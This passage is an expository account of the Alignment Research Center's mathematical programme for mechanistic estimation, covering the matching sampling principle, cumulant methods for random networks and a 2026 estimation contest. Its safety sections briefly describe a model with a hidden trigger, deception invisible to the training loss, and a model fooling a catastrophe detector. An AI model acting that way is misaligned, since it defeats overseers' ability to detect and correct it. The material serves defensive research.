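The objective approach ran into difficulties. Christiano and colleagues proved that, for products of correlated normal variables, computing an accurate estimator that is linear in the predictors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical puzzle. They conjectured that dropping the linearity restriction doesn't help. For the permanent of a matrix, a sum related to the determinant, they could build an accurate estimator by regression, but it sometimes gave negative answers for matrices with only positive entries. They concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to work. Two years after the original paper, ARC had a better idea of what it wanted from an estimator but had not found one that met those requirements.

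### Explaining instead of extrapolating

Monte Carlo sampling satisfies the definition of a heuristic estimator, since it takes a quantity and returns a guess. ARC doesn't want it because it doesn't explain the result. If a thousand runs of a program all output 1, that is strong evidence that the program nearly always outputs 1, but the runs don't show why. ARC calls this inductive reasoning, in which one infers that there must be some reason for the pattern and extrapolates. A deductive, or "mechanistic", estimate has to derive the answer from the program's structure.

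Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference by asking how many integers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number and $-1$ if it has an odd number. The quantity to estimate is the average

$$S = \frac{1}{2^{30}} \sum_{i=1}^{2^{30}} \lambda(i).$$

Suppose someone evaluates $\lambda$ at $m = 20$ integers and finds 8 even and 12 odd, which happens to be the split for the integers from 1 to 20. The values add up to $-4$. The two methods use this result very differently:

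$$S_{\text{sampling}} = \frac{1}{m}(-4) = -0.2, \qquad S_{\text{mechanistic}} = \frac{1}{2^{30}}(-4) \approx -0.000000004.$$

The sampler extrapolates from the 20 integers it evaluated, so it estimates that 40% of the integers, or about 429 million, have an even number of prime factors. The mechanistic estimator assumes that $\lambda$ is $+1$ half the time and that its values at different integers are unrelated, so the 20 evaluations change its estimate only for those 20 integers. It estimates 536,870,910, two fewer than half of $2^{30}$.

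The mechanistic estimate is much more accurate here, even though it learns so little from the data. If the values behave like independent coin flips, its typical error in estimating $S$ is about $2^{-15}$, or 0.00003. Twenty random draws give a typical error of about 0.22, and sampling would need roughly $2^{30}$ draws to do as well as the mechanistic estimate. If the presumptions were wrong, sampling would do better. Had $\lambda$ been $-1$ everywhere, sampling would have revealed this at once, while the mechanistic estimate would have stayed near zero until somebody supplied an argument for changing it. Either method can use randomly chosen integers, because an estimate is mechanistic as long as it doesn't rely on unseen cases resembling seen ones.

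Winer wrote that the independence assumption was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude, the company's AI, proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis implies that the sum of $\lambda$ up to $N$ grows no faster than $N^{1/2+\delta}$ for any $\delta > 0$, about what independent coin flips would give. This supports the estimate of zero, but a bound on the sum doesn't establish that the values are independent.

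An estimator that relies on arguments also needs some way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Checking every input is a valid proof that a program always outputs 1, but it leaves one wondering why every check succeeded. In 2022 Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggested scoring an explanation $\pi$ of a fact $\varphi$ by roughly

$$\log_2 \mathbb{G}(\varphi \mid \pi) - |\pi|,$$

where $|\pi|$ is the length of the explanation in bits. For a program with ten yes-or-no inputs that always outputs 1, there are 1,024 outputs to explain. If each were a coin flip, the chance of this happening would be $2^{-1024}$, so having no explanation scores $-1024$. An exhaustive check removes all doubt about the fact but uses about 1,024 bits to list the results, so it also scores about $-1024$. Suppose instead that the program's last step asks whether some bit or its opposite is true. One can point that out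 in a dozen bits or so, and nothing remains to be explained.

ARC developed this idea in 2024 under the name surprise accounting. An explanation's score is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains about the fact once it is explained, and the best explanation has the lowest score. The 2022 paper describes plain length as too crude a measure, since some steps of an argument are more surprising than others, and nobody has settled on the right measure. A good one would help ARC because it hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, which needs something to optimise.

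### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's theory assumes that there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. A heuristic argument accounts for this, but mathematicians don't seem to have recognised it until many decades later. Christiano, Neyman and Xu believed that a significant majority of such well-studied regularities now have adequate heuristic explanations. Their best candidate for an exception was the consistency of strong systems of axioms, for which it is unclear what an explanation would be.

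The principle is too vague to prove as a claim about all of mathematics. The Alignment Research Center took up Gowers's question of why mathematicians believe unproved statements and turned it into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are chains of simple logic gates that can also be run backwards. A circuit $C$ that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits has the property $P(C)$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random function, each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of producing such an output, so the expected number that do is $2^n$ and the chance that none do is about $e^{-2^n}$. For $n = 10$, the expected number is 1,024 and the chance of none is about $e^{-1024}$, so a circuit with the property would be an outrageous coincidence.

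The conjecture is that a fast algorithm $V$ exists which reads a circuit and a string of advice $\pi$, such that

- for every circuit with property $P$, some advice of reasonable (polynomial) length makes $V$ accept, and
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

The advice serves as the reason. It needn't be a proof, because $V$ may wrongly accept some circuits as long as these are rare. The conjecture would follow easily if every true statement of the form "no such input exists" had a short proof, so refuting it would require showing that some such statements have no short proof. ARC has not proved the conjecture, and even a proof wouldn't provide a way to find the advice.

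Random circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proposed a version of the conjecture that replaces the circuits with very wide neural networks with random weights. This version makes sense only if a random network behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Using an approximation from physics-style work on wide networks, they found that this happens exactly when the activation function, which is applied at each layer, is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so it fails this test unless it is shifted. The dependence between outputs also shrinks slowly as networks get wider, so making it exponentially small might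 take exponentially wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true.

### The matching sampling principle

For years ARC wanted good mechanistic estimates but had no standard for how good they needed to be. In 2025 it adopted the matching sampling principle as its standard. This principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling.

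Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be a network, or any other function, with parameters $\theta$ and two inputs. The input $c$ sets a context, and the quantity of interest is the average output over random $x$ in that context. The principle as the Alignment Research Center states it is that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ such that for all parameters $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, of length at most $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

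1. $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. It is mechanistic.

The time limit and the error bound match what sampling achieves with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator gets about as much computing time as 10,000 runs of the network and must be at least as accurate as their average. The contexts prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, which it could do if there were only one quantity to estimate. The explanation is limited to about the length of the parameter list, so it can't contain the answers for all possible contexts.

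For a network with random weights, $\theta$ is empty, the weights become the context, and no explanation is needed. Training puts structure into the weights that an estimator would miss without advice. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would also have roughly a trillion parameters, and it would have to be enough for typical questions about the network. According to Christiano, a very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state might need about $n$ more bits of advice.

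The basic statement is only that an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds that for every training algorithm $T$, there should be an algorithm $E$ that produces the explanation and takes at most a constant factor more time. $E$ is given the same random choices that $T$ makes, and builds the explanation while $T$ trains the network. If explaining cost as much as training, developers would pay twice as much for the model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

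ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling, because some quantities have no further structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits but only the first 10 affect the output, and by chance it outputs 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can include the fact that 90 of the bits don't matter, but there is no reason for the 49%, so the estimator has to run the cases. If it has time for just 512 of them, it will do only somewhat better than sampling. ARC expects the same kind of estimator to do much better than sampling on a trained network, which has a lot of structure, but this is a hope and doesn't follow from the requirement to match sampling.

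ARC thinks this principle is a clearer target than its earlier ones because researchers can test, by proof or experiment, whether a proposed method performs at least as well as sampling. The principle also leads directly to an application, estimating how often a model does something catastrophic. Hilton has presented it as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Its weak point is the third condition, that the method be "mechanistic", because that word is undefined. Sampling itself meets the other two conditions, so the principle would be trivially true without the third. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work.

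### From estimates to a safer model

The route that Winer describes has four steps:

1. While the model trains, a second process records the structure that training adds to the weights.
2. It turns that structure into advice for an estimator.
3. The estimator combines the advice with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Developers train the model to lower that estimate.

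This does not require the model to misbehave in a test, and the estimator could even cover inputs that nobody can produce. For example, a model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Nobody could test for this by sampling inputs without first factoring the number. ARC wants to describe the inputs flexibly enough that developers could still train the behaviour out.

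The first two steps are the least developed. Winer's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned with no training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights. Recovering the weights from that description takes an enormous amount of computation, so ARC might need a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to run. Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked.

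The third step uses ARC's catastrophe detector, which a capable model might fool. ARC therefore proposes adding mechanistic anomaly detection. If $C$ is 1 when the detector flags a catastrophe and $A$ is 1 when an output looks safe for an unusual reason, developers would train the model to minimise the average of $\max\{C, A\}$. This approach depends on a method that ARC hasn't worked out.

Winer thinks the most neglected question is what to align the model to. ARC needs a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world. He thinks the most plausible target is an AI that helps its users stay safe and learn, and defers to their future selves on hard questions. ARC would still have to distinguish an AI that improves the world from one that persuades its user that the world has improved. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years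 could cut a 20% risk of AI takeover to 19.6%. He has already factored in the likelihood that the plan fails.

### Obfuscated code

Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation, the scrambling on which ARC's backdoor theorem relies, is possible for any program. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. The 2022 paper already contained a version of this problem, in which nobody can efficiently prove, under standard assumptions, that a scrambled circuit always outputs 1, even when it does.

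This doesn't contradict the basic matching sampling principle, which only requires that a good explanation exist. The original, unscrambled program could be part of the explanation. Finding the explanation is hard, so ARC wants to watch training instead of inspecting the finished weights. Whenever the model learns a fact, the explaining process should add it to the advice. The estimator would then have every fact the model has learned, including any science, still unknown to people, that a harmful plan relies on. Winer thinks it likely that one can extract all these facts from training, and that extracting them from the finished model would be completely infeasible. Cryptography supports the claim about the finished model, but there is no comparable argument for the claim about training.

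### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that the plan could work. He then wrote a sequence of posts about the obstacles, and ARC supported and publicised the sequence. He admitted that he had never fully understood what Christiano and Mark Xu had in mind, so he might be misrepresenting parts of it. He still thought the research had a decent chance of producing a useful practical technique.

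One of Matolcsi's main objections was about finding explanations. A network does an endless number of things, and an explanation of limited size can't cover all of them, so some process must choose what to explain. Matolcsi called this extremely hard. Ordinary training has the same problem, but there the loss determines what is worth learning. Deception might make no difference to the loss during training, so an explanation chosen according to the loss could leave it out. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now wants one explanation of everything the network has learned, instead of explanations chosen for particular behaviours. The explanation leaves out unstructured details, which the estimator handles by using more computing time. He acknowledged that this makes the plan look much more ambitious.

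Defining a catastrophe raises different problems. The question becomes fully formal if one network generates the inputs and another labels the outputs. But the generating network learned from real data, so somebody has to explain it too. A model that uses the internet, hires people or designs another AI also acts through things outside its own weights. Explaining how those things behave by the goals they were given would be dangerous, because it doesn't show whether they reach those goals by legitimate means. Christiano agreed about the danger of an AI building another AI. He said ARC's methods can't guarantee that all future systems will be aligned, and that an AI doing alignment research would need good techniques just as human researchers do.

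Matolcsi's objection about real-world data influenced ARC the most. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write, a fact that can't be derived by analyzing the model's computation. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some such facts as given. But it might also take "the model behaves well when asked" as given, and so miss deception. One ARC researcher at first answered that a theory that applied convincingly to neural networks would be valuable even without solving this problem, but later conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it.

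Christiano's 2026 answer is to separate facts about the world from facts about the computation. An explanation can rely on samples to learn how often people ask for help with homework, since nature hasn't been optimised to fool anyone, but everything the network does with such facts needs a mechanistic explanation. In 2025 ARC still thought it might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. Now it wants to derive how much losing a queen hurts a model's chances in a chess game, more accurately than it could by playing out many games. Christiano also argues that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a process that prefers simple facts about the data wouldn't accept that claim as a fact about the data.

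ARC has not tested this separation on a real model. Christiano wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first, where ARC could not attribute a failure to the data.

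## ARC's tests of estimation without sampling

ARC began testing its ideas on language models in 2024, before it had settled on matching sampling as the standard for its methods. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a small model would give a particular output when that output was too rare to appear in any sample they could practically draw. By 2026 ARC had a method that clearly outperformed sampling, but only on networks with random weights.

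### Rare outputs of small language models

The models were transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two or four layers. Each model read a short string of random tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicted the next one. The strings were of eight kinds, including Spanish words, scraps of Python code, and capital letters after "He screamed:". For each model and each kind of string, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens and asked how often the model would rank each one first.

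To get the true probabilities, ARC ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each kind and kept only targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use 65,536 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually not produce the target even once.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs on which the target is likely, sample from those, and then correct for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new distribution, then

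$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{target}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{target}]\right].$$

An input that is a thousand times as common under $q$ as under the original distribution therefore counts for a thousandth as much. The simpler method raises the probability of each token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target's score. The other method takes a random walk through whole strings, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

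The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Quadratic logit decomposition records the last list of activations, $v$, on each random string and splits it into two uncorrelated parts, $v = a + b$. It then treats the parts as independent, so any $a$ can be combined with any $b$. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick makes it possible to count those that produce the target without checking every pair. The other method, a crude baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

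Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores about 6.7 and one ten times too high about 1.4, so the score penalizes underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. Before scoring, they also adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but someone estimating the chance of a real catastrophe would have no true probabilities to fit the curve to.

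Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve barely beat guessing the same number every time, which is roughly what plain sampling amounts to here. The token-by-token search did best on the smaller models and the random walk did best on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

The method closest to ARC's theory therefore performed worse than importance sampling, which searches for bad inputs. ARC stayed interested in it because importance sampling works only if that search succeeds. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard cryptographic scrambling. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the output as random. ARC's method would also allow a new kind of training,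 because its estimate doesn't depend on finding bad inputs. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers already find bad inputs and train on them.

The experiment tested behaviour very different from the failures ARC worries about. The tokens in each string were independent, unlike those in real text, and the rare behaviour was a single token, which a developer could filter out. Quadratic logit decomposition also relies on activations collected by running the model on samples, so it was at most a first step towards a mechanistic estimate.

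### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

For its next major test, ARC switched from trained transformers to networks it could analyse. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. This is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who worked on the language models. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund the research.

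The network has $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons each. Every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates the average of each output over all inputs. If the average were also taken over random networks, it would be zero by symmetry.

The algorithm is a more developed version of cumulant propagation, ARC's 2022 method of passing summary statistics through a computation. It never runs an input through the network.

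The statistics it passes along are cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable $X$ is its mean $\mu$, and the second is its variance. The third is $\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu)^3]$, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Sets of variables also have joint cumulants, the simplest being the covariance of a pair. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third upwards are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from normal. They tend to be small in a wide random network, because each neuron adds up many small contributions from the layer before, and such sums are close to normal.

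Multiplying by the weights is the easy part. If a layer's activations have means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, then after multiplication by $W$ they have means $W\mu$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern with more copies of $W$. The activation function is harder, because it bends the distribution. To deal with it, Wu and colleagues write the function $\phi$ as a sum of Hermite polynomials. For a neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

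$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\hat{\phi}_k\,\sigma^k\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{He}_0(x) = 1$, $\mathrm{He}_1(x) = x$, $\mathrm{He}_2(x) = x^2-1$, $\mathrm{He}_3(x) = x^3-3x$, and so on. The coefficients $\hat{\phi}_k$ depend on the function and on the neuron's mean and variance. These polynomials are convenient because every one after the first averages zero over a standard normal variable.

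One neuron is enough to show how this works. Suppose the first layer squares eight independent standard normal inputs, and a neuron in the next layer computes

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(X_1^2 + \dots + X_8^2\right) - 1$$

and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. What is its average output?

Each $X_i^2$ has mean 1, variance 2 and third cumulant 8. For independent variables, cumulants add, and a factor of 1/4 multiplies the first cumulant by 1/4, the second by 1/16 and the third by 1/64. So $Z$ has mean $8/4 - 1 = 1$, variance $16/16 = 1$ and third cumulant $64/64 = 1$. The expansion of ReLU for a neuron with mean 1 and variance 1 begins

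$$1.083 + 0.841\,(z-1) + 0.121\left[(z-1)^2 - 1\right] - 0.040\left[(z-1)^3 - 3(z-1)\right] + \dots$$

Averaging over $Z$ removes the second and third terms, because $Z$ has mean 1 and variance 1. The bracket in the fourth term averages to the third cumulant, which is 1. An estimator that treated $Z$ as normal would ignore this term and give 1.083. Including the third cumulant gives $1.083 - 0.040 = 1.043$. The exact answer is 1.038, so this one correction removes nearly nine-tenths of the error. Sampling would need about 30,000 runs to get a typical error that small.

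The neurons in a full network are correlated, and most of the effort in estimation goes into tracking those correlations. The simplest rule estimates the covariance of two different neurons after the activation function by multiplying their covariance before it by the function's average slope at each neuron. If both neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope of ReLU is 1/2, so a covariance of 0.06 becomes 0.015, which is within about 2% of the right answer. Covariances between different neurons are typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a network of width $n$, and the rule's error shrinks as the network gets wider.

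The same rule fails when a neuron is paired with itself. For an input variance of 1, it gives a variance of 0.25 after ReLU, when the correct value is 0.34, and widening the network doesn't reduce the error. The algorithm handles these repeated terms separately, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When the highest order it tracks is odd, it also keeps one summary number from the next order up. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

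The whole procedure, for a highest order $K$, is then:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Multiply by the weights and update all cumulants up to order $K$.
3. Apply the activation function and update them again using the Hermite expansions.
4. Repeat for every layer, multiply by the final weights, and return the means.

Other researchers had already estimated means and covariances without sampling, and one group had used the method to train small image classifiers. Wu and colleagues extended the method to any order and worked out how its error depends on the network's width.

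### The two theorems

Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computing time. With cumulants up to order $K$, the average squared error is about $1/n^K$ and the computing time is about $n^{K+1}$. The algorithm uses the smallest $K$ that reaches the required accuracy.

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a fixed number of layers, independent normal weights and polynomial activation functions. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $M_\theta$ the network and $\varepsilon$ the error tolerance, which may shrink as the network widens but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. According to the first theorem, there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ such that for every output $i$,

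$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\varepsilon)_i - \mathbb{E}_X[M_\theta(X)]_i\big)^2\Big] = O(\varepsilon^2),$$

and it runs in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for this accuracy, and each run takes time proportional to $n^2$, so the two costs match up to a constant factor. This is ARC's matching sampling principle for one kind of network.

The second theorem improves on sampling when the estimate has to be fairly precise. If $\varepsilon^2 = O(1/n^2)$, the time falls to $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$. For a network 1,000 neurons wide and a squared error of one in a million, sampling takes $10^{12}$ steps and the faster algorithm takes $10^9$, ignoring constants.

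The factorised version of the algorithm saves time by storing the higher cumulants more compactly. For 256 neurons, the third-order cumulants form a three-dimensional array of almost 17 million numbers. Most of these can be computed from much smaller tables, because each layer adds its departures from normality in a structured way and the later weights only transform them. The factorised version works with the smaller tables throughout and gives exactly the same estimates in about $1/n$ of the time, ignoring constant factors that grow with depth.

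Both guarantees hold in the limit of large width, and the constants hidden in the $O$ depend on the number of layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows roughly as $(L/n)^K$. If so, doubling the depth at order 4 would multiply the error by 16, whereas the error of sampling wouldn't change. The theorems don't yet apply to the networks in the main experiments, because those networks use ReLU, which isn't a polynomial. Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proofs to cover it.

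### Measurements at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on random ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They varied the highest order of cumulant tracked from 1 to 4. They computed the true averages by running each network on about 17 billion inputs.

At width 256 and with 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With 4 hidden layers, the gain was about 10 to 100 times. With 8, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The algorithms did poorly on narrow networks, and adding higher-order cumulants could make the estimates worse. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its sample points more evenly, gained a factor of 1 to 10 over ordinary sampling. The algorithms' error shrank with width at the predicted rate, which is good evidence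 that the theory applies to ReLU networks, though the proofs don't yet cover them.

These comparisons count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. The count leaves out some repeated work that ARC's code does but that better code could avoid. When measured in real time on B200 graphics processors, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but their performance relative to sampling was generally worse than in the FLOP comparisons. A small share of the operations, which the researchers had written in slow Python code, took most of the time. They expect to fix this with more effort.

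The test on rare events matters more for ARC's purposes. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a small probability. They gave the cumulant method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero for probabilities much below one in 5,695. The cumulant method's typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, about two in a million. It remained better than the alternatives down to about two in 100 million, where no method did much better than guessing zero.

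One of those alternatives estimated the mean, variance and third cumulant of each neuron by sampling, and then extrapolated from them in the same way. It came second, so the gain came partly from using third cumulants and partly from computing them from the weights. The range is still modest compared with the one-in-$10^{18}$ catastrophe in ARC's example of why sampling fails.

The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them for training. The researchers trained two "student" networks 8 neurons wide to imitate a random "teacher" 16 neurons wide, all with 4 hidden layers. One student learned from samples and the other from cumulant estimates, with about the same compute per step. The student trained on cumulant estimates learned well, but slightly less efficiently. The researchers suggest that this may be because the method's guarantees apply to random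 weights, and training moves the student away from them. Sampling errors also tend to cancel over many steps, while a cumulant estimate can be wrong in the same direction each time.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. ARC said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it was very confident its methods could be much improved, especially on deep networks. It also wanted to see how much progress language models could make on a research problem with a well-defined score, so it encouraged contestants to use them.

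A contestant submits a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of every neuron. Any method is allowed, including sampling. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the score is the squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, and lower is better. The share has a minimum value so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute. If a program goes over budget on a network, its estimate for that network is replaced with zeros.

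| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Budget (FLOPs) | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May | 256 | 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ | none |
| Phase 1, from June | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, to October | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ | $100,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) gives the details of the first two rounds. In every round, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

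ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. In Phase 1 of its White-Box Estimation Challenge, the best entries mostly used variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, partly so that cumulant methods could compete.

One of the strongest published Phase 1 entries came from a contestant using the name skibidi toilet (2026). *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* uses the fact that doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so the average output is a known constant times the average over input directions. The program runs the network on 66,048 directions, arranged in opposite pairs and spread so evenly that they average any polynomial up to degree 5 exactly. It also corrects the first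 two layers with exact formulas, so it is a sampling method that includes some mathematics of the kind ARC uses. Its squared error was about $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ at 41% of the budget. ARC's cumulant method had an error of $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly 30 times as large, at three times the full budget.

Other contestants tried to improve the cumulant method. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a version by Team Puffi that reconstructs the fourth-order cumulants from a few patterns instead of tracking them all. Its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order algorithm, but still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling. Another contestant, trim_qewas, gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer. It would have scored $5.5 \times 10^{-8}$, about half of skibidi toilet's $1.07 \times 10^{-7}$, so much of the error in deep networks seems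 to come from inaccuracies in the tracked statistics that build up from layer to layer. No published method explained the two best scores on the public leaderboard, and they disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the entries.

Phase 2 suited ARC's approach better. 504aldo, a one-person team, published a program based on ARC's factorised third-order algorithm in *Everything we tried* while the round was still open. It was in about tenth place in September. ARC's original algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget on these networks. 504aldo reduced this to about a quarter of the budget, partly by compressing the contributions of earlier layers, which become simpler as they pass through the network. In 504aldo's measurements, analytic methods scored about 200 times better than sampling on networks of this shape.

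Part of the program's accuracy came from the discovery that the fourth-order information it needed was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant per layer. The program could therefore get this information with almost no extra computation, and using it halved the error. 504aldo doesn't know why the relation holds, and fitted the constants to sample networks. Another contestant looked for the same relation in a different estimator and found that it weakened with depth, but the two contestants had measured different quantities. Claude wrote all of the program's code under 504aldo's direction. Other people soon entered copies of the program, and one improved its score by changing a single line, so people outside ARC have used its algorithm.

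The September standings were provisional because the prizes depend on a re-run on fresh networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) also set aside $30,000 of the prize money for the methods that most improve ARC's understanding. ARC said it was less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody can decipher. The contest shows that outsiders can make the cumulant method use much less compute on wide random networks, but careful sampling was still ahead on narrow, deep ones at the end of Phase 1.

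### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose to begin with random networks. It describes this as a bet that it can first find good methods for untrained networks and then work out how to adapt those methods after each step of training.

That second part is mostly a plan. The cumulant method can ignore most relationships between neurons because random weights make them small, but after training those relationships might be the ones that matter. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a random part, which the method could handle much as it does now, and a structured part, which training selected to reduce the loss. Finding the structured part would probably require a record of the training, and they leave the details to future work. Their inputs also follow a simple mathematical formula, which sidesteps the problem of real-world data that Matolcsi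 raised.

Researchers who want estimates for trained models still use sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of sampling that focuses on rare events among a transformer's activations, with Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition as a baseline. It describes ARC's newer work as complementary because that work's guarantees and experiments cover only random networks with simple inputs.

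The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a separate collection of very small trained networks, *AlgZoo*, for studying the harder problem. It contains transformers and recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC failed to understand that one as fully.

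Other researchers have explained small networks that do modular addition or check whether brackets match, but ARC doesn't think this brings the field close to understanding the AlgZoo models in the sense it wants. It thinks such problems are neglected partly because people are confused about what counts as an explanation. *AlgZoo* argues for working on them because fully understanding a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions. Explaining the 432-parameter network would therefore be real progress for ARC, but only a small step towards understanding the models it hopes to make safe. The random networks in Phase 2 of the contest are easier to estimate, even though they have 16.8 million parameters each.

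## The mathematics behind Timaeus's programme: singular learning theory

ARC tries to predict what a particular network will output, while Timaeus asks why training produces that network rather than another that fits the data equally well. Timaeus's approach comes from Watanabe's singular learning theory.

### Why counting parameters misleads

A statistical model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how strongly small parameter changes affect the predictions, and it is positive definite when a small step in any direction has some effect. Fitting a straight line is regular, since changing the slope or the intercept always gives a different line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

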